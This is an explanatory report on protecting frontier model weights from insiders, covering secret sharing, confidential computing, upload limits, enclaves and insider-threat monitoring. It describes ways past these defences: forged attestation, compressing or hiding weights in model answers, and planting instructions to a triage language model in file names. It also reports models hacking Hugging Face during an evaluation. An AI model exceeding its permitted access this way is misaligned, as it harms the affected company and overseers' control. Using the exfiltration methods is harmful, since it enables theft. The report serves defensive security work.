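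Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to their update and the other subtracts. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have updates of 4, 9 and 2. Ana and Ben agree on 5, Ana and Chloe on 8, and Ben and Chloe on 3. Ana sends 4 + 5 + 8 = 17, Ben sends 9 − 5 + 3 = 7, and Chloe sends 2 − 8 − 3 = −9. The random numbers cancel out when the server adds these up, so it gets 15, the sum of the original updates.

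Secure aggregation protects against some insiders. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes a large phone-based system, it keeps individual updates encrypted even from someone who can read the server's memory inside the data centre. The server's work grows with the square of the number of users, which in practice limits each group to hundreds of users.

But secure aggregation hides the users' data, not the model. The server needs the sum to calculate the next set of weights, and it then sends the complete, readable weights to the participants in the next round.

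### Giving each site only some of the layers

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the one before, transforms it using its own weights, and passes on a new list. A lab can therefore give the first few layers to one site, the next few to a second, and so on. During training, text enters at the first site, activations pass from site to site, and the last site compares the output with the correct answer. Corrections travel back along the same route, and each site adjusts only its own layers, without needing to see another site's weights.

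Split learning divides a model between two parties. A hospital, for example, could run the first layers on its patient records and send only the activations to a company that runs the remaining layers. Neither party needs to hold the whole model, although the usual purpose, as with federated learning, is to protect data.

The most useful evidence on dividing a model by layers comes from Pluralis, a company that trains models on volunteers' machines over the internet. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in May and June 2026. Pluralis divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines joined and left the training run, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and each held a single stage. Separate coordinating programs carried the activations between stages and held no weights.

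Traffic between the stages was a major obstacle. One passage of text produced about 671 megabits of activations at each boundary, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit home connection. Pluralis reduced this traffic a hundredfold using the method in *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), which restricts the model's structure so that a much shorter list of numbers can carry the same information across each boundary.

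The run needed about 59% more computing power than a conventional cluster of data-centre chips to process the same amount of text. The model learned almost as well as a comparison model trained in a data centre. A lab with fast connections between its sites would probably lose less efficiency. In the middle stages, where volunteers connected over the internet, graphics cards were busy only 42–50% of the time, compared with 81–87% in the first and last stages, which ran on data-centre connections. Part of that difference arose because Pluralis deliberately kept spare capacity there in case volunteers left.

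Pluralis had everything it needed to put the whole model together, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. The company ran machines in all seven stages, and every 500 training steps it saved checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights, to cloud storage. The claim was true of the volunteers, who could join only the five middle stages and so could reach at most 20 of the 32 layers.

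Pluralis has since tried a larger model. Its *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-weight run in September 2026, but that run was a systems test on about an eighth as much text.

### Parts that stop fitting together

Even when a model is divided by layers, someone can steal it by joining, copying one stage, leaving, and returning under another name to copy the next. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by regularly changing the weights so that parts copied at different times don't fit together. The paper, also by researchers at Pluralis, was presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

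Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model's first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. The system picks a random number, say 2, multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second stage by it. The stages now multiply by 12 and 2.5, and the model still multiplies by 30. Half a minute later the system picks 4, and the stages become 48 and 0.625, which again make 30. A thief who copied the first stage before this second change and the second stage after it would have a useless model that multiplies by 7.5 (12 × 0.625) instead of 30. A real model uses large tables of random numbers instead of single numbers (2,048 rows by 2,048 columns for the language model in the paper's timing test), and the machines discard them after use.

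Long and colleagues tested this on two small language models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models performed practically the same. With a change every 30 seconds, running the 1-billion model took about 3% longer and used about 10% more graphics memory. In tests on three sizes of the old GPT-2 model, the changes added 1.6% to training time. Long and colleagues also simulated a theft by stitching together mismatched layers and retraining the result. This took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train the model from scratch.

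These are small drawbacks for a strong protection, but the tests had important limits. Long and colleagues simulated the system on a single machine and did not test attacks that exploit timing or other side effects of the hardware. The protection also depends on most participants being honest and on any attacker controlling only a small share of the machines.

That last assumption matters most inside a company. A thief who is present at one change learns its random table and can convert a stolen part by one step, so the thief needs to reach every stage within three consecutive steps. If the system assigns machines to stages at random at each step, Long and colleagues calculate the chance of this as (1 − (1 − *p*)³ʳ)ˢ, where *p* is the fraction of machines the thief controls, *r* is the number of copies of each stage and *s* is the number of stages. With ten stages and four copies of each,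 a thief with 1% of the machines has a chance of about one in 2.8 billion. With 10% of the machines the chance is 3.6%, and since the thief can try again every half minute, the theft would probably succeed within an hour. Keeping each participant permanently in one stage makes the theft much harder. But an administrator who controls all the machines is certain to succeed, because *p* is 1.

### One company, one set of administrators

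Every frontier lab already divides its models among machines, because no single chip can hold one. Meta, for example, trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips (Avraham et al.). This division doesn't protect the weights from insiders, because the same administrators can usually log in to all of the machines. To get any protection from it, a lab would have to give different administrators access to different machines.

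A lab could do this within one building by giving different teams the passwords to different groups of machines, which would avoid the slow connections that Pluralis had to work with. The practical place to divide access is between groups of layers, because much less data crosses there than within a layer. As *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) explains, the more common way to train very large models also splits individual layers across chips. The chips that share a layer then have to exchange data constantly, over links approaching a terabyte per second.

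How much this helps depends on who has power over both sites. At the invented rate used earlier, a 0.1% chance per person per year of stealing the weights, a site with ten administrators has about a 1% chance of having at least one thief. The chance that two such sites both have one is about 0.01%. If a central team of five people can log in to both sites, the chance that the team includes a thief is about 0.5%, fifty times as high, and adding a third site would not reduce it.

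The central team includes any engineer who can change the sites' shared training software without review, and anyone who manages the company's cloud account or resets its passwords, even if their job title doesn't include "administrator".

A lab also has ordinary reasons to put the model back together. The tools that compress a finished model or copy it to other data centres are usually built for a complete set of weights. Each site can save checkpoints of only its own layers, but a researcher who wants to examine a checkpoint on another cluster will want all the layers.

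Evaluations can run on a divided model, but distance makes them slow. The median round trip among Pluralis's volunteers took 28 milliseconds. With seven stages, that delay alone would add about 0.2 seconds to each token, limiting a single conversation to about five tokens a second. Long and colleagues cite a similar speed, six tokens a second, for an earlier system that ran a 70-billion-weight model over the internet. The delay would be negligible if the machines were in one building.

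Research into the model's inner workings is harder to do under divided custody. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from inspecting the weights, including for safety evaluations. A lab could keep one assembled copy for this research on a few closely guarded machines, but a thief would then target that copy.

### What divided custody does to debugging and experiments

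The Pluralis run also shows how engineers can work when they can't look inside parts of their own system. Avraham and colleagues couldn't log in to volunteers' machines, so they built two monitoring systems. One read the messages machines used to find each other, and the other collected whatever performance figures the machines reported.

This was enough to keep the run going but not always enough to explain what went wrong. The copies of one middle stage had trouble synchronising around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, and Avraham and colleagues could say only that the most likely cause was network problems on the volunteers' side. They also measured how far copies of a stage had drifted apart, but they had saved weights only from Pluralis's own machines, so they couldn't check their suspicion that the volunteers' copies had drifted further.

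At a lab, the problem would be milder because the people on the other side of the boundary would be colleagues who answer messages. Still, an engineer investigating a sudden jump in training error often doesn't know which layers are responsible. With divided custody, the engineer would need help from several teams before knowing what to ask for.

Restarting training after an interruption could be a bigger problem. Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training for the largest Llama 3 model, about one every three hours. Suppose a restart needs one person from each of seven teams, and each team can respond immediately 95% of the time. All seven can respond immediately only 70% of the time. The rest of the time, thousands of expensive chips sit idle until the last team responds. In practice a lab would automate its restarts, and the people who run the automation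 would have power over every site.

Trying out new designs would take longer too. Every stage has to wait for the slowest one, so a researcher who adds layers or changes their size may have to rebalance work across every site. A lab can avoid most of this delay by leaving small experimental models undivided and splitting only its largest training runs. That would spare most researchers, but not the engineers who run those large models.

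### Shares that reveal nothing

A group of layers is still valuable on its own. Long and colleagues point out that a thief with a large part of a model can keep those weights fixed and train only the missing ones, for a fraction of the original cost. Secret sharing doesn't have this weakness, because it splits a value into shares that reveal nothing about it until a chosen number of them are combined.

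The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at the secret:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*

The first person gets the point (1, 10), because 7 + 3 = 10. The second gets (2, 2), because 7 + 6 = 13, and subtracting 11 leaves 2. The third gets (3, 5), because 7 + 9 = 16, and subtracting 11 leaves 5.

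Two points determine a line. If the first two people meet, they can calculate that the value changed by 2 − 10 = −8 in one step, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from (1, 10) gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. The first and third people's values differ by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps. That is also 3 per step, so they get the same secret.

The first person knows only that the line passes through (1, 10). A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 10, and a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so one share doesn't help in guessing the secret. To require three people instead of two, the scheme uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

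### Computing without putting the weights together

People can also calculate with a shared number without recovering it. Suppose the 7 in the example is a model weight, and the model has to multiply it by an input of 4. The first person multiplies their share, 10, by 4 and gets 40, which leaves 7 after dividing by 11. The second multiplies their share, 2, by 4 and gets 8. These two people recover a secret by doubling the first value and subtracting the second, which here gives 2 × 7 − 8 = 6. That is correct, since 4 × 7 = 28, which also leaves 6. Neither person learned the weight from the other's share.

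This is a simple case of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together while keeping their inputs secret from one another. In principle, it could let a lab run a model without anyone having its weights, which is what federated learning seems to promise.

Running a language model while keeping its weights secret from every party is far too slow in practice. Anyone who knows a weight's input and output can divide to recover the weight, so the numbers passing between layers have to stay secret too. Multiplying two secret numbers requires the parties to exchange messages, as do many of the other operations inside a language model, and a model performs billions of these operations for every token.

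*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites speeds from earlier work for LLaMA-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. One multi-party system took about five minutes per token, and another took about eight. At five minutes per token, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. The same paper reports that running a model in hardware-protected memory slows it by less than 7%.

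Newer systems are faster, but still far too slow for a frontier lab. *FuseFSS* (2026) tested a two-server design on current graphics cards with BERT-large, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by today's standards. The design reduced four measures of overhead by 16% to 26% compared with Sigma, the best earlier system of its kind. A frontier lab would need improvements of many thousandfold, and training takes more computation than running the model because it also sends corrections back through every layer.

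Adding custodians makes collusion harder but slows the model further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four raised the running time of one very small model from 72 to 158 milliseconds, and of another from 466 to 1,811, not counting network delay.

### Where split custody works

Secret sharing is practical for data that a lab stores but rarely uses. The lab can encrypt terabytes of weights and split only the key, which is short enough to write on a card.

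Stored checkpoints are the best candidates for splitting into shares held by different people. Pluralis's run lasted 60,000 steps, so saving every 500 steps produced about 120 copies of the weights, and a lab may keep such copies for years. Each copy that someone can open alone is another target for a thief. Researchers seldom need an old checkpoint urgently, so they can usually wait a day for two people to bring their shares.

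The main danger is losing the key. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of being dishonest and a 1% chance of losing their share, and that these chances are independent:

| Who can open the backup | Enough dishonest holders to open it | Too few shares left to open it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.1% | 1% |
| Two out of two | 0.0001% | 2% |
| Two out of three | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
| Three out of five | 0.000001% | 0.001% |

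The numbers are invented, and the smallest ones mean little because key holders, like approvers, can be pressured together, but the comparison is still useful. Requiring both of two key holders makes theft much less likely but doubles the chance of losing the backup. Requiring any two of three reduces both risks compared with relying on one person. The holders should work in different departments and not all report to the same manager.

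Splitting a key among several people also works for the keys that approve new software or grant access to a cluster. A split key is harder to bypass than an approval rule in software, because no one person has the whole key.

When the holders combine their shares, whoever controls the computer they use can copy the key. Threshold cryptography avoids this by letting each holder do part of the decryption with their own share, as in the multiplication example, so the complete key never exists in one place. The decrypted weights still do, because a lab has to load them into the memory of its chips to run the model, and on an ordinary machine an administrator can read that memory.

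## Can hardware and network limits stop administrators from copying weights?

Approval rules and restricted interfaces are software, so a system administrator with full control of a server can get around them, such as by replacing the approval program with one that approves every request. They can also read decrypted weights from memory. The lab has to decrypt the weights to run the model because, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains, the operations involved require direct access to their values.

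A lab can limit its administrators without relying on software they control. It can buy processors that lock their own memory, and it can make the building's outbound network connection too slow to send a model out.

### How a server can use weights its administrator can't read

Confidential computing means running software in hardware-protected memory that the machine's own administrators cannot read. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it works on a server that pairs an Intel processor with Nvidia's B200 AI chips. A lab could protect its weights on such a server like this:

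1. The lab stores the weights only in encrypted form. A separate key server holds the key, and the administrators of the model's servers have no access to it.
2. The model's server starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside the computer. The Intel processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the server's operating system never receives.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The Nvidia chip produces a signed report of its own. This signed proof is called attestation.
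4. The key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If anyone has changed even one line of the software, the fingerprint won't match and the key server will refuse.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the Nvidia chip over an encrypted link.

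An administrator who copies the server's memory gets encrypted data, and one who installs a modified program to save the weights to a disk never gets the decryption key.

Accounts differ on whether the weights stay encrypted inside the Nvidia chip. Asad and Grunseid say they do, but *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that the chip's memory holds unencrypted data behind a hardware barrier. In both accounts, an administrator working from a keyboard cannot reach the weights. The difference would matter to someone who could open the chip and probe its memory.

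### Who could still read the weights

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the lab approves software with a hidden line that sends the weights elsewhere, the key server will give that software the key. The power to copy the weights thus shifts from administrators to the people who approve programs and those who run the key server. This is still an improvement, because a lab needs many people to keep thousands of servers running but only a few to approve the software that handles the weights. The lab can require two-person approval within this smaller group and split the key among its members.

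An approved program can also leave the weights exposed. If it lets users type commands inside the virtual machine, the hardware can't stop them from reading the weights. Chipmaker employees who control the signing keys could also, in principle, certify a fake machine as genuine.

Servers with several linked chips have another gap. On the B300 servers that Yin and Wang tested, the operator still runs the program that directs traffic between the chips, and attestation doesn't yet cover that program or its settings.

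### What confidential computing costs in speed

Recent measurements of performance loss range from almost none to more than a third. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports the lowest figures for older hardware, measured on Nvidia's H100, the chip generation before the B200 and B300.

| Chip and task | Speed lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| H100, running a model | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
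| B200, running a model, tuned software | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, running a model, standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300, running a model | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| B200, training on eight chips | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Yin and Wang found that the arithmetic itself runs at 99.8% of normal speed. Most of the slowdown when running a model comes from communication between the main processor and the AI chip, which must be encrypted. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, each instruction sent to the chip took about 12 microseconds longer. A test program that sent 181 instructions separately for every step took 2.4 times as long as usual, but only 4% longer when the instructions were bundled together.

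Good engineering can recover much of the lost speed. Changing one setting closed 57% of the gap in one of Yin and Wang's tests, and a rewritten loading program cut the time to load a model with about 120 billion weights from 287 seconds to 8.4.

Training is harder to speed up, because the chips constantly exchange data and must encrypt all of it. On a training run with $100 million of computing, a 10–13% loss would cost more than $10 million. Asad and Grunseid tested a single server with eight chips and did not measure traffic between servers, so their figure is weak evidence about the loss on a frontier run with many thousands of chips. Most of Yin and Wang's results are single runs on hardware they had for a limited time. Both teams work at confidential-computing companies.

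These percentages also don't reflect the loss of the detailed profiling tools that engineers use to find out why a program is slow. Nvidia's chips disable them in confidential mode because they could leak protected data. A lab would probably have to tune its code on unprotected chips, using a model not worth stealing, and then move the code to the protected chips.

### What someone can do with a screwdriver

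Confidential computing is weaker against people with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing through. It cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts, while earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such equipment. Current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way, so the recordings contain patterns. Chuang and colleagues used these patterns to recover the key that an Intel processor uses for attestation, which is how a machine proves that it is protected. They could then forge this proof, and they passed Nvidia's checks while running programs without any protection.

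Two other attacks published in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, used similar devices on an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, Intel and AMD responded to all three by saying that their products aren't meant to withstand attacks requiring physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the repeating encryption and concludes that the makers would have to change the hardware to fix it. Intel's older protection for personal computers didn't have this flaw, but it could cover only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version covers up to a terabyte.

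The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in someone else's guarded data centre, but it is less reassuring for a lab where the insider may be the technician who replaces faulty memory. Still, Chuang and colleagues needed both control of the server's operating system and access to its circuit boards. A lab can make such an attack harder by giving those two kinds of access to different people and not letting anyone work on the machines alone.

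Even if the lab guards its own machines, a thief could extract an attestation key from another server of the same type and use it to pass off an unprotected machine as genuine. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. The key server would release the weights only to processors on that list.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret of an older generation of AMD server processors. A lab should keep processors with known weaknesses of this kind off its list, even if their attestation reports show them as fully up to date.

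### Making the exit too narrow

A network limit can still protect the weights after the other defences have failed. Ryan Greenblatt proposed the idea in the 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most secrets are small, but a frontier model is a very large file, and a thief has to get all of it out of the building:

copying time = file size ÷ bandwidth

Copying a 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a data centre connection. Limiting the connection to 10 megabits a second would increase that to about 18.5 days, giving the security team more than two weeks to notice.

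The limit has to be enforced by a separate device that the server administrators can't reconfigure. It then holds even against someone with full administrator rights over the AI chips, as a proponent of the limit pointed out in the discussion of Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues' *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026).

But a lab can't set the limit below what it legitimately has to send out. For a model that serves the public, that is mainly answers to customers. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, so a thief who could use the whole allowance could move 2 terabytes in a little over three days. If the lab spread the traffic evenly over ten data centres, each with its own limit, a thief who controlled one of them would need about a month. Rinberg and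 colleagues propose compressing the text before it leaves, so that the lab can set a lower limit without delaying customers.

Internal research needs to send out much less data than customer service does. Suppose 500 researchers each take out 20 megabytes a day in charts, scores and sample answers. That adds up to 10 gigabytes a day, or just under 1 megabit a second. At that rate, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take 200 days. A research cluster can therefore have a much tighter limit than the servers that handle customer requests, if the lab keeps the two separate.

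The difficult cases are the rare, very large transfers a lab has to make when it moves a new model to another data centre, delivers it to a cloud partner or stores a backup elsewhere. On the network, these transfers look the same as theft, so they need their own route, which a lab can open only with a second person's approval.

### How a thief can shrink the file

A thief can compress the model before sending it. The stolen copy doesn't have to run quickly, so the thief can use methods that would be useless in a commercial product. Brown and Mazeika estimated in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that such methods could make a model up to 16 times smaller with little damage to its quality. The 18.5 days in the example would then fall to about 28 hours.

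Compression also gives the lab less time to catch the thief. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calculates the chance of a successful theft as (1 − *p*)ᵀ, where *p* is the chance of detection each day and *T* is the number of days the theft takes. With an invented detection rate of 10% a day, a thief would succeed 14% of the time with the full file and 89% of the time with the compressed one. To make the theft take 18.5 days again, the lab would have to cut the limit to one-sixteenth of its current level.

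Someone who has taken over a model's servers could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, for instance through the choice between two equally good words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks whether the model would plausibly have produced each answer. In tests, this limited a thief to at most 0.5% of the hidden data they could otherwise send, so a theft that would have taken two days would take over a year. To block the hidden data as well as detect it, the lab would have to hold back every answer until it passes the check.

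Limits on outbound traffic do almost nothing to prevent distillation, which needs only a model's answers. Anthropic counts 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack. If each transcript is 20 kilobytes, a 10-megabit-per-second connection could send them all in under three minutes. The limits don't protect algorithmic insights either, because these may amount to a few lines of code.

### The weight enclave

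The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a draft by the SL5 Task Force, is the most detailed public plan for combining these defences. The Task Force is a non-profit group that aims to make RAND's highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier labs. Under the draft, a lab does its most sensitive work on a network with no internet connection. Inside that network, weight enclaves hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights.

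Each enclave has to fit in a single building. A hardware device limits how much data can leave the enclave, even to the rest of the lab's network, and larger transfers have to go on an encrypted drive. Only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed can run inside. The AI chips have to protect their own memory without relying on the server around them.

No chip on the market meets all of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, still depend on the main processor for part of their protection. Current chips also can't stop someone from combining approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks the weights. The draft doesn't set a figure for the outbound limit, which would depend on the model's size and the threats a lab expects.

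The demands on staff are severe. Everyone who uses the isolated network, including researchers who never enter an enclave, must do so from a specially built room, normally without windows. Phones and other wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are banned there. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the top level of vetting needs a continuous escort. Operations on the weights need two people's approval.

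Thiergart and colleagues try to protect productivity by keeping as much work as possible out of the enclaves. Researchers can write and run experimental code on the wider isolated network without a full review, as long as the code stays in a confined environment. Less dangerous models can also run on that network. To use less of the outbound allowance, the enclave can summarise results before sending them, or remove the long reasoning a model writes before its answer.

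The draft also allows the secure rooms to be in a city such as San Francisco, far from the data centre. Its lead author had said in a talk the year before, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* (Thiergart, 2025), that moving frontier engineers to the desert would be extremely hard because none of them wanted to go.

These measures would help people who train models on familiar software or test them from outside. They would help interpretability researchers much less, because their work needs the weights and so has to run inside the enclave, where the draft bans interactive coding. These researchers typically write a few lines of code, look at the result and change them, but in an enclave every new version would have to be tested and signed before it could run. A lab could reduce this burden by approving flexible tools in advance, but more flexible tools would also be more useful to a thief.

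The escort rule also seems to undo some of the draft's other concessions. A researcher with the second-highest level of vetting could work on the isolated network only when accompanied by a colleague with the highest level. The lab would need many escorts unless it vetted most of its researchers to the highest level.

A model in an enclave also couldn't serve the public over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab whose models do most of its research, so using them internally is worth more than selling access. They accept that, even for such a lab, the limits may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

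Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that preparing for this level of security doesn't in itself slow down research, because a lab can develop the tools now and leave them switched off. The Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to full protection within six months. Preparing this way postpones most of the disruption to researchers, and may avoid it entirely if the danger never becomes serious enough, but the windowless rooms would still be just as hard to work in once the lab needed them.

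### What labs have deployed

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on data leaving the secure environments that hold its weights, calling them preliminary and experimental. At that stage, they helped mainly by requiring engineers to find out what data was leaving and why, which made unusual transfers easier to spot. The company expected eventually to lower the limits enough that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would have great difficulty getting the weights out undetected. It has not published the limits or any measurement of how they affect research.

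OpenAI isolated much of its research network in the summer of 2026, mainly because of what its models might do. Some had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Its policy committed it to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

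OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the new rules. Programs that run model-written code now need stronger sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI disconnected riskier work from the internet and arranged its networks so that one compromised program can't open a way out by itself. It also removed vulnerable services that many projects shared and reduced the number of permanent administrator privileges.

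These rules should hinder a dishonest employee as well as a dangerous model. If an engineer's program can't reach the internet, it can't upload the weights, and an engineer without permanent privileges has fewer chances to remove that restriction. But OpenAI did not explain who can change the network rules, or whether one person can do it alone.

OpenAI said the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. OpenAI has since released Astra. The company also expanded its monitoring of models alongside this work, and estimated that the expanded monitoring would use about 20% as much computing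 power as the activity being monitored. That is more than most of the measured losses from confidential computing.

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in 2026 while it added monitoring, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Neither company has published how much of its delay came from isolating networks rather than other safeguards, so the two-week figure is little help in estimating how much isolation hinders work once it is in place.

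Part of OpenAI's delay came from adding protection to systems that researchers were already using. After the Hugging Face incident, its engineers had to examine each paused workload before it could restart, and some workloads needed changes first. A lab that builds isolated environments before its models require them can move projects over one at a time while other researchers keep working.

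## How well does AI-assisted monitoring find a malicious employee?

Even with access rules, split keys and network limits, some people can legitimately open valuable files. To catch a thief among them, such as Linwei Ding at Google, a lab has to monitor how they use that access.

Behaviour analytics software learns each user's normal activity and flags departures from it. A lab can add a language model that reads the flagged activity and picks out the cases a person should examine. These tools can help a great deal in tracing a known theft, but they are much weaker at discovering one, mainly because almost everyone they flag is innocent.

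### From a log entry to a decision

AI-assisted monitoring starts with logs, which can cover logins, badge scans, opened files, downloads from code repositories, USB devices, outbound transfers and questions typed into internal AI tools. Software joins these records by account name and time so that an investigator can see what one person did that day, in sequence.

Next, the software calculates a baseline for each person. Suppose a researcher called Maya usually copies about 20 gigabytes of data a day from the lab's storage to the machines where she runs experiments. Her daily totals have a standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary, of 10 gigabytes. One Tuesday she copies 80. A simple anomaly score is

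*z* = (*x* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

where *x* is the day's total, *μ* is her average and *σ* is her standard deviation. Maya's score is (80 − 20) ÷ 10 = 6. If her totals followed a bell curve, she would reach a score that high about once in a billion days. But research data doesn't follow a bell curve. A researcher may have forty quiet days and then copy an entire dataset, so software that assumes a bell curve will treat ordinary events as nearly impossible.

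Comparing Maya with her peers gives a different score. If the other researchers on her team copy an average of 60 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 30, she scores only 0.67. Most systems use both comparisons because the peer comparison can miss a thief whose team moves a lot of data, and the comparison with a person's own past can miss a thief who increases their copying gradually. Someone who copies 5% more each week will be copying about twice as much after 15 weeks, though no day looks unusual compared with the week before.

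The software then combines the scores for volume, time of day, location and type of file. Some systems take a weighted sum. Others train a neural network to reconstruct normal days from a compressed summary, and give a high score to any day the network reconstructs badly. Either way, the score measures how rare the activity is, not whether the employee is malicious. The lab chooses a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alert.

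A language model can do the first round of triage, sorting alerts by urgency. It reads the alert together with Maya's project assignments, calendar and recent support tickets, and might find that her manager moved her on Monday to a project that uses the dataset she copied. Older software can't easily use this kind of explanation because it is written in ordinary sentences. But a thief can plant a false explanation by filing a convincing ticket before copying the data. A thief might even put instructions to the model in a file name or a code comment.

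Alerts that survive triage go to a human investigator, who looks for other kinds of evidence, such as an undisclosed second job. The investigator may have to ask Maya's manager about her, which can damage her reputation even if the answer clears her. The lab then decides whether to close the case, keep watching, restrict her access, interview her or call the police. In its 2026 guide to building an insider-threat team, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends drawing members from several departments. That makes sense for this last step, since a security analyst can read a log but may know little about employment law or why a researcher has been upset at work.

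### Why research looks suspicious

Behaviour analytics works best when people do similar things every day. A payments clerk at a bank opens the same few programs during the same hours, so a 3 a.m. login followed by a large download stands out.

A researcher may work at odd hours, move a lot of data and open unfamiliar folders in an ordinary week. Training runs fail at night, and the person responsible gets up to fix them. Half a team may work until morning before a deadline. Datasets and saved copies of models are large, so almost any serious experiment involves large transfers. When an experiment succeeds, ten people may join the project within a day and start opening folders they have never opened. Good researchers also read about work outside their own project, because another team may already have tried their idea.

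A lab can remove some of these false positives (alerts about people who have done nothing wrong) by giving the software more context. With data on who is on call tonight and who changed projects this week, the software can avoid flagging the late logins and new folders that result. This helps honest employees, but it also helps a thief whose assignment involves the material they are stealing, as Ding's did.

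Fixed rules avoid much of the problem. Few employees ever have an innocent reason to send model weights to a personal cloud account, so an alert about that deserves attention whatever the person's habits are. The restricted interfaces described earlier make more such rules possible because they limit each researcher to a narrow set of normal operations and measure how much data the researcher exports. Anomaly detection has to cover the rest, including most documents and nearly all algorithmic insights.

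### Most alarms are false

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom are thieves. Once a year it runs a test that catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest people. The test flags four or five thieves and about 50 honest employees, so only about 8% of those flagged are guilty.

The general formula is

share of flagged people who are guilty = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate (the fraction of employees who are thieves), *s* is the fraction of thieves the test catches, and *f* is the fraction of honest people it flags. Here *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01. The result depends heavily on *b*, which no lab knows. With one thief among the 5,000, fewer than 2% of the flagged employees would be guilty. With 50 thieves, nearly half would be.

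Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a thief are 1 to 999. A flag is 90 times as likely for a thief as for an honest person, so it raises the odds to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. That is still a poor reason to accuse anyone. A second, equally strong piece of evidence, unrelated to the first, would raise the odds to about 8 to 1. An investigator therefore gains more from one new kind of evidence than from another week of download records.

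Monitoring software runs all the time, so a much smaller share of its alerts are real than from a single test. Suppose the lab runs the same test on each of 250 working days, and each thief copies files on ten of them. The test catches a thief on 90% of those ten days and flags 1% of everyone else each day. In a year it produces about 12,500 false alerts and 45 true ones, so about one alert in 280 is real. If each day's errors were independent, 92% of the honest staff would be flagged at least once. In practice, the same people would be flagged repeatedly. An engineer who repairs the computing cluster at night might be flagged every week, while an accountant might never be flagged.

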